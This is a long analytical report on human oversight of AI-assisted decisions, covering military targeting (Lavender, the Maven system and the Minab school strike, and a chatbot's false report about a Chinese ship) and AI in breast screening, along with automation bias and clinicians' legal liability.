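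The study can't confirm that West Point's training, which includes courses on working with AI, explains the cadets' results. The cadets all attended one American academy and 72% were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

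Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. But the Navy's investigation made clear that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The example shows how easily a writer can attribute a disaster to either automation bias or algorithm aversion when nobody has measured what the crew would have done with the same information from another source.

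### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

The experiments count against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to machines, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone checked the names in Gaza. The officers said the army had told them they did not need to examine the software's reasons or the raw intelligence. An officer who follows that instruction may distrust the software and still approve a name in 20 seconds. Similarly, when procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to senior commanders rather than to an operator's automation bias.

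Participants in the experiments could also say no at no cost. An officer under pressure to produce targets may not be able to. Suppose a reviewer receives M names, of which a share e are wrong, and has to approve Q of them. The reviewer can reject at most M − Q names, so the catch rate can't exceed:

(M − Q) ÷ (M × e)

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 names on a list of 100 are wrong and a reviewer must approve 95. The reviewer can reject only five names, so even a perfect reviewer would catch only 50% of the errors. One who also rejects some correct names would catch fewer. The officers described pressure for more targets, not a fixed quota, but that pressure would also reduce the number of errors caught. A survey with questions about one strike at a time cannot detect this effect.

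The error rates also differed. In the West Point experiment, half of the advice was wrong, so cadets who knew their aircraft kept encountering bad recommendations. Lavender's names were reportedly right nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of names without hearing of a mistake is in a very different state of mind from a cadet in the tenth round of a 12-minute survey.

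One of the officers said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, the day of the Hamas attack, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's blog, participants in the Israeli experiments who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Anger may therefore raise approval of strikes regardless of who or what recommends them, and comparing AI with human analysts would not reveal an increase that affected both equally.

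The evidence conflicts on one point. A soldier quoted in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* reported having "much more trust in a statistical mechanism", whereas the average participant in the Israeli experiments preferred human analysts. Both can be true, because some people may trust software more even if the average person prefers human analysts, and those people may be more likely to end up working with it. But a few quotations can't show that such trust was common. On present evidence, the officers' account is better read as a description of orders and workload than as proof of a psychological bias. If so, training reviewers to be sceptical would do little good unless the army also gave them the time, evidence and freedom to reject names.

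One of Shereshevsky's worries would remain even if humans checked every target perfectly. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find more. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 in a year. Each strike could pass review while the total destruction grows enormously. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the US hit 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 strikes on Iran, a pace that gives the worry some force. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy much less.

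### What data would decide

The IDF could settle much of the factual dispute with its own records, if the software kept them. The records would need to show what the reviewer opened for each name, how long the review took and whether the reviewer approved the name. They would also need to cover the whole process, because another analyst may already have spent a day on a file that the reviewer approved in 20 seconds. Weekly records of the cutoff would show whether commanders lengthened the list by accepting less certain names.

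Approval records alone can't give a catch rate, because they don't show which names were wrong. An independent team could investigate a random sample of names, including rejected ones, using evidence the software didn't have. Alternatively, the army could plant names it knows are wrong and withdraw them before anyone could order a strike. It wouldn't need many. If reviewers caught 5 out of 50 planted names, the true catch rate would probably be between 4% and 21%. If they caught 40, it would probably be between about 67% and 89%.

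To find out why reviewers let wrong names through, the army would also need to compare how they review names from software and equally reliable names from human analysts, under the same orders and in the same weeks. Reviewers with automation bias would approve more wrong names from the software than from the analysts, even when they had the time and permission to check. Reviewers with an aversion to the software would reject more of its correct names than of the analysts'. If reviewers approved names from both sources within seconds, orders or workload would be the more likely cause.

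Researchers could test part of this outside a war by repeating the Israeli experiment with recommendations they know to be right or wrong. They could make one in ten wrong and tell a randomly chosen group of participants to approve a certain number. If that group still preferred human analysts but caught far fewer of the wrong recommendations than the other participants did, the officers' account would be consistent with the experimental findings.

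## Maven and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base, and the strike apparently happened because people had left that label unchanged for years. The dispute over Lavender, by contrast, is about how closely officers checked names that software had picked. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump has blamed Iran, and his administration has not accepted responsibility.

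US planners were also using an AI-assisted targeting system called Maven, and officials disagree about how much it contributed. Several groups were supposed to check the target, and the error got past all of them. Most of what the public knows about how that happened comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

### What Maven does and where people approve

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes military staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, rank them and help staff choose munitions. It also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

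Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The second account fits Minab better. Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a naval base is a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance from a list that has grown over decades.

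Unlike the boxes in the radar experiments, Maven's cue was therefore a recommendation to strike a place that its users had already labelled in their records.

People approve a deliberate target at several points. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies data on the target. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, keeps the target list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. The New York Times reported that Central Command officers have to check the data they receive, and that intelligence officers should update old data with recent satellite imagery. Albergotti describes another review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If these reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new images. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike.

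Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional step in US doctrine that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

### How the school stayed on the list

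The school building had once belonged to the base next door. The New York Times found from satellite images that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that describes a 2018 image with bright walls and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

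People familiar with the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the building still had a military code when the DIA passed its data to Central Command. The agency had been paying more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. Its main target database also dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder, and the automated replacement is years late.

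According to Torpey, Bloomberg reported in June that one analyst had spotted changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official says the analyst also identified the building as a school. The official says this information did not spread far enough between agencies and never reached the people developing targets.

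In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine's office complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If so, each review may have made the record look more reliable, although nobody had added new evidence about the building.

Senior officials had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, summarises a CNN report in which three sources said that these officials received messages about the age of the intelligence, which was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen's later CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. On this account, the commanders knew that parts of the target list might be badly wrong, though not that it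 included a school.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmations. If rechecking one target hypothetically took an hour, ten people could recheck 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks. Unlike a Patriot crew, a government that decides when to open a campaign can often find that much time. Planners could also have started with the oldest records.

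The Defense Department's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, according to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. That one person would have needed 25 weeks to review the targets at an hour each. Crootof puts the number originally hired across the department at about 166, which is consistent with a 90% cut. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

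The cuts also affected the "no-strike lists" of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that shrinking the office stopped its work on updating the lists, which were already out of date. More staff might still have missed the school, but they would have been looking for civilians, while a target developer mainly looks for evidence that a site is military.

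Maven is the last step in the process. The Minab compound went into Maven with other candidates, labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied on Maven too much and that some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected that.

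If those officials are right, users treated the absence of a warning as evidence that a site's record was current. Suppose 2% of the records on a list are out of date. If the software catches 90% of those, only about 0.2% of the records it leaves unflagged are out of date. If it doesn't check for outdated records at all, 2% of the unflagged records are out of date, but they look the same on the screen. In Chen and Terrence's experiment, some gunners took the absence of a cue to mean that no enemy was there, but their aid was at least searching for enemies.

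### The death toll and the unpublished report

Estimates of the dead run from 157 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, counts at least 157. The Associated Press reports that the group has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the upper limit at 168. Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died. Cohen cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, but the Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's total. The Airwars figures have the best support because they rest on identified people, but the group had no access to the site.

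The Pentagon's findings would help to settle the cause, but it has not released them. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to Cohen, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the delay was because failures going back years needed more examination. Another source said the Pentagon was "in damage control".

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a 15 October Bloomberg story that top officials intended to hold the report on the strike until after the November elections. As of early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

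The delay may also have affected later strikes. Investigators interviewed service members about what had gone wrong, but CNN's sources said Central Command restricted the results to a handful of officers while commanders who could have learned from them were still choosing targets in Iran. Central Command also held off on a standard review in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but another CNN source said the military could have done both at once.

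A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey quotes the mission's finding that the US failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. That test covers every feasible check of the target, including those nobody made.

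### Humans, software or the process

Officials first blamed human error. In March, they told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A week later, Albergotti's sources said the people who gather intelligence and build target lists had missed the changes in the imagery or failed to record them. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can, and even an internet search could have found the school.

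That may be true of software told to search the internet for schools, but there is no evidence that anyone gave Maven this task. The version in use received a wrong label and returned a recommendation.

By September the explanation had changed. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery. Palantir denied that its software was at fault. Its spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said the government kept primary responsibility for data quality.

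These positions can both be true, because software can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for something it doesn't do. Albergotti's sources mostly explained how the label went wrong, while Bloomberg's also explained why nobody corrected it before the strike.

The evidence for overreliance is still thin. Nobody has shown publicly that a particular reviewer skipped a check because of Maven. CNN's account also includes a competing explanation, that commanders knew the data were old and went ahead to save time, which they might also have done with a paper list.

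An older case shows that the same mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was overstretched. The same may have happened before the Minab strike. Maven may have made the process faster, because staff could assemble a very long target list before anyone had rechecked the old entries.

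Crootof argues that the Defense Department's deeply flawed process for choosing targets matters more than whether AI took part. Bad data, hurried approval and human bias can all cause a mistaken strike, and AI can make each of them do more damage. Crootof doesn't think a human in the loop solves this, because people and machines working together make errors of their own. The remedy would be a process designed around the weaknesses of both, and the Pentagon had started to build one. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools for that purpose, but the department later scrapped the plan's policies and most of its jobs.

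Crootof also gives a practical reason to put effort into checking. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. That correlation doesn't prove that better checking caused the success, but it suggests that protecting civilians need not reduce military effectiveness.

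Crootof made this argument in April, and later reports mostly strengthen it. Each known failure in the Minab case involved a handover between people or databases, or a check that somebody had made optional. The argument's weakness is that "the process" covers everything from a 1980s database to a commander's deadline, so blaming it doesn't identify what the Pentagon should fix first.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. That shortage makes it harder to tell whether a check was missed because a commander failed to order it or because there were too few people to do it.

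### What "a human made the final decision" establishes

On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting at Minab but that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role remains unresolved. No public account contradicts Petraeus. If he is right, Maven did not start the attack by itself, and investigators can ask the person who approved the strike what they knew and why they approved it.

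The statement doesn't establish that this person knew about the school or had any means of finding out. A commander who approves a target described as a "naval facility" has decided only to strike a naval facility. The statement also leaves open how long the person looked, whether they saw a warning about old data, and whether they could have removed the target without falling short of what their superiors wanted. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

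More approvals don't necessarily help either. Suppose that n people review a target in turn and each has a chance k of catching an error that the evidence in front of them could reveal. Write h for the share of wrong targets that look right in the record they all use. If the reviewers' lapses are otherwise unrelated, then:

share of wrong targets that pass = h + (1 − h) × (1 − k)ⁿ

The table uses invented values, with k at 0.5.

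| Number of reviews | Wrong targets that pass if the record hides none | Wrong targets that pass if the record hides 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 13% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |

After five reviews, nearly all the remaining errors are ones that reviewers can't detect from the record. A sixth reviewer with the same record would hardly change the result, while one reviewer with a recent satellite image and a web browser might find most of the remaining errors. The error at the Minab school was undetectable to anyone who saw only the targeting database, but it was visible to the analyst who looked at the site in 2019.

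If investigators found that the final approver had only the stale label and no time to look further, punishing that person would make them a liability sink. The case for holding the approver responsible would be much stronger if they had read that the targets needed re-vetting.

### The checks added after the strike

Palantir has since given Maven some of the functions that users reportedly thought it already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that new features "re-review underlying intelligence", look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person.

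Whether this is an independent review depends mainly on the data it uses. Software that rereads the same records can find contradictions between them, such as two dates that don't match, but not a school that none of them mentions. The 2019 note would help only if the software could reach the system that held it, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database. A comparison with Google Maps would add outside evidence, and in this case the map showed the school. Public maps can also be wrong or out of date, so finding no conflict wouldn't prove that a site was military.

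For the person who approves the strike, each new warning is another cue, and so is the absence of one. Write r for the share of out-of-date targets that the software flags, and assume that reviewers remove all of those. Write u for the share of the remaining ones that reviewers find for themselves. Then:

share of out-of-date targets that pass = (1 − r) × (1 − u)

Suppose reviewers caught half of the out-of-date targets before the software arrived, and the software flags 40% of all out-of-date targets. If reviewers check the rest as carefully as before, only 30% of out-of-date targets get through, down from 50%. If they stop checking targets the software hasn't flagged, 60% get through. To do better than they did without the software, they must catch at least 17% of the out-of-date targets it misses.

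The reports from Minab suggest that u may already have been very low for errors of this kind. If so, the software could hardly make reviewers less vigilant, and even mediocre software would be an improvement. That is a good reason to keep the new features, but not to count them as a replacement for the people who used to look for civilians, since the officials' main complaint was that staff had assumed the software was checking when it wasn't.

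The reported anomalies don't show how well the features work, because nobody has said how many errors the features missed. Tests with planted errors would show how many they miss, as they would for Lavender's reviewers. Users also need to know which databases the software searches and how recent the data are.

Someone also has to act on a warning. According to CNN's sources, senior officials went ahead with the strike after being told that the intelligence was old. An automated flag is easier to ignore than a colleague's message if the user can dismiss it with a click. It would be harder to ignore if the strike could not proceed until a named person had looked at new evidence and recorded what it showed. That would take time, which commanders were reportedly trying to save at the start of the war.

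### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a second error from the Iran war, this one introduced by a chatbot. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The resulting intelligence report wrongly said that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, supposedly bound for Iran.

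US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Several headlines about the case use the phrase "almost started a war", which is hard to assess because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

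At Minab the software passed on an old human error, but here it produced a new one, which the analyst put into a report that other people took seriously. Those people may not have known that the claim came from a chatbot, and readers who see only a finished intelligence report have less reason to check the manifest.

Human review can work even late in the process. Someone caught this error, though the summaries of CNN's story don't explain how. A single boarding that might provoke China probably gets far more scrutiny than one entry among a thousand targets, and officials could check the claim against the manifest. But enough people had already passed on the false report for forces to prepare an operation, and the officials who stopped it had little time left.

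## Computer-marked medical images and the clinician's liability

Breast screening is a good civilian setting for studying how people check computer-marked images, because screening services can count their mistakes fairly well. The public record has no count of the wrong targets that military reviewers let through. In breast screening, software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. As in a radar picture, the target may be faint and the background is full of lookalikes. Targets are also scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

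The main difference from targeting is that the correct answer usually becomes known. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries later record many of the cancers that a radiologist missed.

### The first generation of marks

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. In laboratory tests, the software had marked a high share of the cancers on selected images. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

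Seven American facilities that installed CAD between 1998 and 2002 allow a before-and-after comparison. Before CAD, their radiologists found 80.4% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the mammograms from women without cancer. With CAD, they found 84.0% and wrongly flagged 12.8%. (Doctors call the share of cancers found "sensitivity". In this report's terms it is the hit rate, and sensitivity means d′.)

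From those figures, d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, while the criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.07. With CAD, the radiologists were more willing to judge a mammogram positive but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, much like the Israeli radar analysts with the 80% reliable cues. Biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. The hit rate with CAD is uncertain because it is based on only 156 cancers, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

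Those facilities were new to CAD and mostly used film. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether digital images and more practice would help. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of cancer-free women with CAD and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

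More worryingly, 107 radiologists who had read both with and without CAD found 83.3% of the cancers with it and 89.6% without it, a significant difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup. These radiologists also did most of their reading with CAD, so the 89.6% is probably based on little more than 200 cancers, and some sites may have used CAD more for difficult cases. The result has a plausible explanation, though, because radiologists in an earlier experiment were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them.

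The marks were also poor evidence of cancer. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images. A radiologist who has dismissed a few thousand false marks has good reason to dismiss the next one, even when it marks a cancer. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States.

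### When the AI is wrong

Newer software can offer an overall judgement of the image as well as marks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that judgement is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

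| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The last column may understate how often radiologists recognized a wrong suggestion, because they could reject it and still choose another wrong category. The table compares results for right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well these radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion.

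A British experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, had that baseline. The ten readers came from the National Health Service's screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the full results, which appeared in July 2026. The readers first worked alone and six weeks later used a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI.

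When the AI result was reassuring, the readers looked slightly less closely at these cancers. They made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. That is about 10% less time spent looking, which seems too little to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably saw the suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the AI had not flagged it.

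Readers also handled the AI's false alarms better than expected. They cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. In one published example, the wrong marks carried suspicion scores of 35% or less, and such low scores may have reassured readers.

In the second round, readers recalled fewer of the cancers the computer had missed and fewer of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked. A general reluctance to recall may explain part of this, but probably not all of it, since recalls fell by 32 points for the missed cancers and 18 for the healthy cases. The researchers advise developers to concentrate on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding more marks, since cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read instead of 25. Developers may struggle to reduce misses without adding marks if they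 only move the threshold.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a milder effect from a study in Milan, where readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

### The Swedish trial

From these experiments, one might expect AI to make breast screening worse. A large randomised trial in Sweden found that it made screening better.

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), 105,934 women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and a computer assigned each of them at random to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in European programmes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the other procedure, which worked like this:

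1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start but first read the image without any marks.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switched on the AI's marks and looked again.
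5. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, the radiologist had instructions to recall the woman unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

Sixteen radiologists read the images. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read, so the same people worked in both groups.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, compared groups of almost equal size and found that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the group without AI (5.0 per 1,000). The false-positive rate was about the same in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692).

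Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, which tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

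The table shows these results beside those of the American facilities. Only rows from the same country can safely be compared, because the Swedish researchers followed women for two years and the American figures cover one year.

| | Cancers found | False alarms among women without cancer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US facilities before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| The same facilities with CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
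| MASAI, two radiologists | 73.8% | 1.5% | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| MASAI, radiologists with AI | 80.5% | 1.5% | 3.03 | 0.66 |

In Sweden, d′ rose, meaning that the radiologists and the AI together were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and they did this with little more than half the human work.

The trial shows that AI didn't raise interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It doesn't show that AI reduces them. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be chance. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused trouble. About half of the extra cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue were high-grade, which makes it less likely that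 most were harmless.

### Why the AI helped in Sweden

Some of the gain probably came from better software. The Swedish trial used a deep-learning system trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations. In earlier studies, the same version gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45% of the interval cancers.

Radiologists also used the AI differently. CAD marked most images and left the radiologist to sort through the marks. In the Swedish MASAI trial, only about 30% of the mammograms could have marks, and these appeared after the radiologist had looked at the images. The AI was most important for selecting which images got a second reading. When two radiologists read everything, they spend half their effort on second readings of images that are nearly all normal. MASAI kept second readings for the tenth of images where cancer was most likely.

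It also kept a radiologist on every image, who could still recall a woman with a score of 1.

MASAI changed the software, the number of readers and the order of reading all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A radiologist who saw a low score before looking at the image may have been just as easily reassured as the British readers.

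The Swedish and British results can both be true. When the reviewer sees everything, the share of targets found is R × H + (1 − R) × U. Here R is the share of cancers that get the AI's top score, H is the share of those that radiologists find, and U is the share of the others that they find. If about three-quarters of all cancers are the kind that screening finds and the rest are interval cancers, the earlier studies imply an R of about 0.77. If radiologists found 93% of the top-scored cancers (an invented figure) and 39% of the others, as in the British experiment, they would find 81% of all cancers, close to the Swedish result. If they found 71% of the others, as the British readers did alone, they would find 88% of all cancers. A screening programme could therefore beat two radiologists and still miss many cancers because the AI had reassured the person reading the image.

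One way to avoid that loss is to hide the AI's result at first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the image went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than two radiologists alone. Since the AI could only add cases for discussion, it couldn't lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer at the first reading. However, this approach saves radiologists no work on the first readings.

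An easier option would be to hide the AI's result until the radiologist has finished a first reading. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist, argues that forming one's own reading first is the easiest way to avoid anchoring on the AI's answer. This is an opinion, and MASAI tested only part of the idea, since it hid the AI's marks but not its score. A radiologist in a hurry may also skip the first reading unless the software requires it.

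### Who takes the blame

Screening with AI still produces mistakes, and the nearest human operator often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators, although the automated systems around them had made the situation hard to understand.

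Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to English law. They start from the usual arrangement, in which an AI system makes a recommendation and the clinician either accepts it or makes their own decision instead. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Developers also have a reason to like this arrangement, because a product that only supports clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one that makes diagnoses.

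Their example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can't see how it reached the recommendation and may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Ignoring the recommendation is risky because it may be right. Clinicians could make their own decision first and then compare it with the system's, but if the two differ, they still don't know which to follow. Mondaq reports the same complaint from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors: a doctor who rejects good advice may face a negligence claim, and one who follows bad advice may become the liability sink.

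An injured patient also has practical reasons to sue the clinician. To win against the developer, the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in the software, which is expensive and may be very hard with an opaque system. English product liability law dates from 1987 and, as of 2024, appeared not to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the hospital, which has the money, usually pays the damages. But the claim still depends on finding the clinician at fault. The clinician could try to recover some of the money from the developer, unless the developer has excluded this by contract.

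The argument fits radiologists less well than it fits a doctor with an insulin recommendation. A radiologist has the image and can find a visible cancer without understanding the software at all. A liability sink, as the term is used here, had no means of preventing the error, and a radiologist with enough time often does. The description fits better when a radiologist clears a spot that looks harmless and the AI had given it a high score for reasons nobody can see. It also fits when a hospital sets a reading pace that leaves no time to check. Lawton and colleagues accept that most radiology systems provide information instead of making the decision, which is closer to what they recommend. (Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".)

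### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Brown researchers asked more than 1,300 ordinary people to act as jurors in hypothetical cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. The participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI.

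Penn State reports that jurors in a hypothetical case were less likely to find a radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the two had disagreed. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions of the case.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong reduced the harsher judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. A juror who already knows that the patient had the disease and sees one correct mark may wonder how anyone could have ignored it. The same juror might be more understanding after hearing how many wrong marks the radiologist has to dismiss in a normal week.

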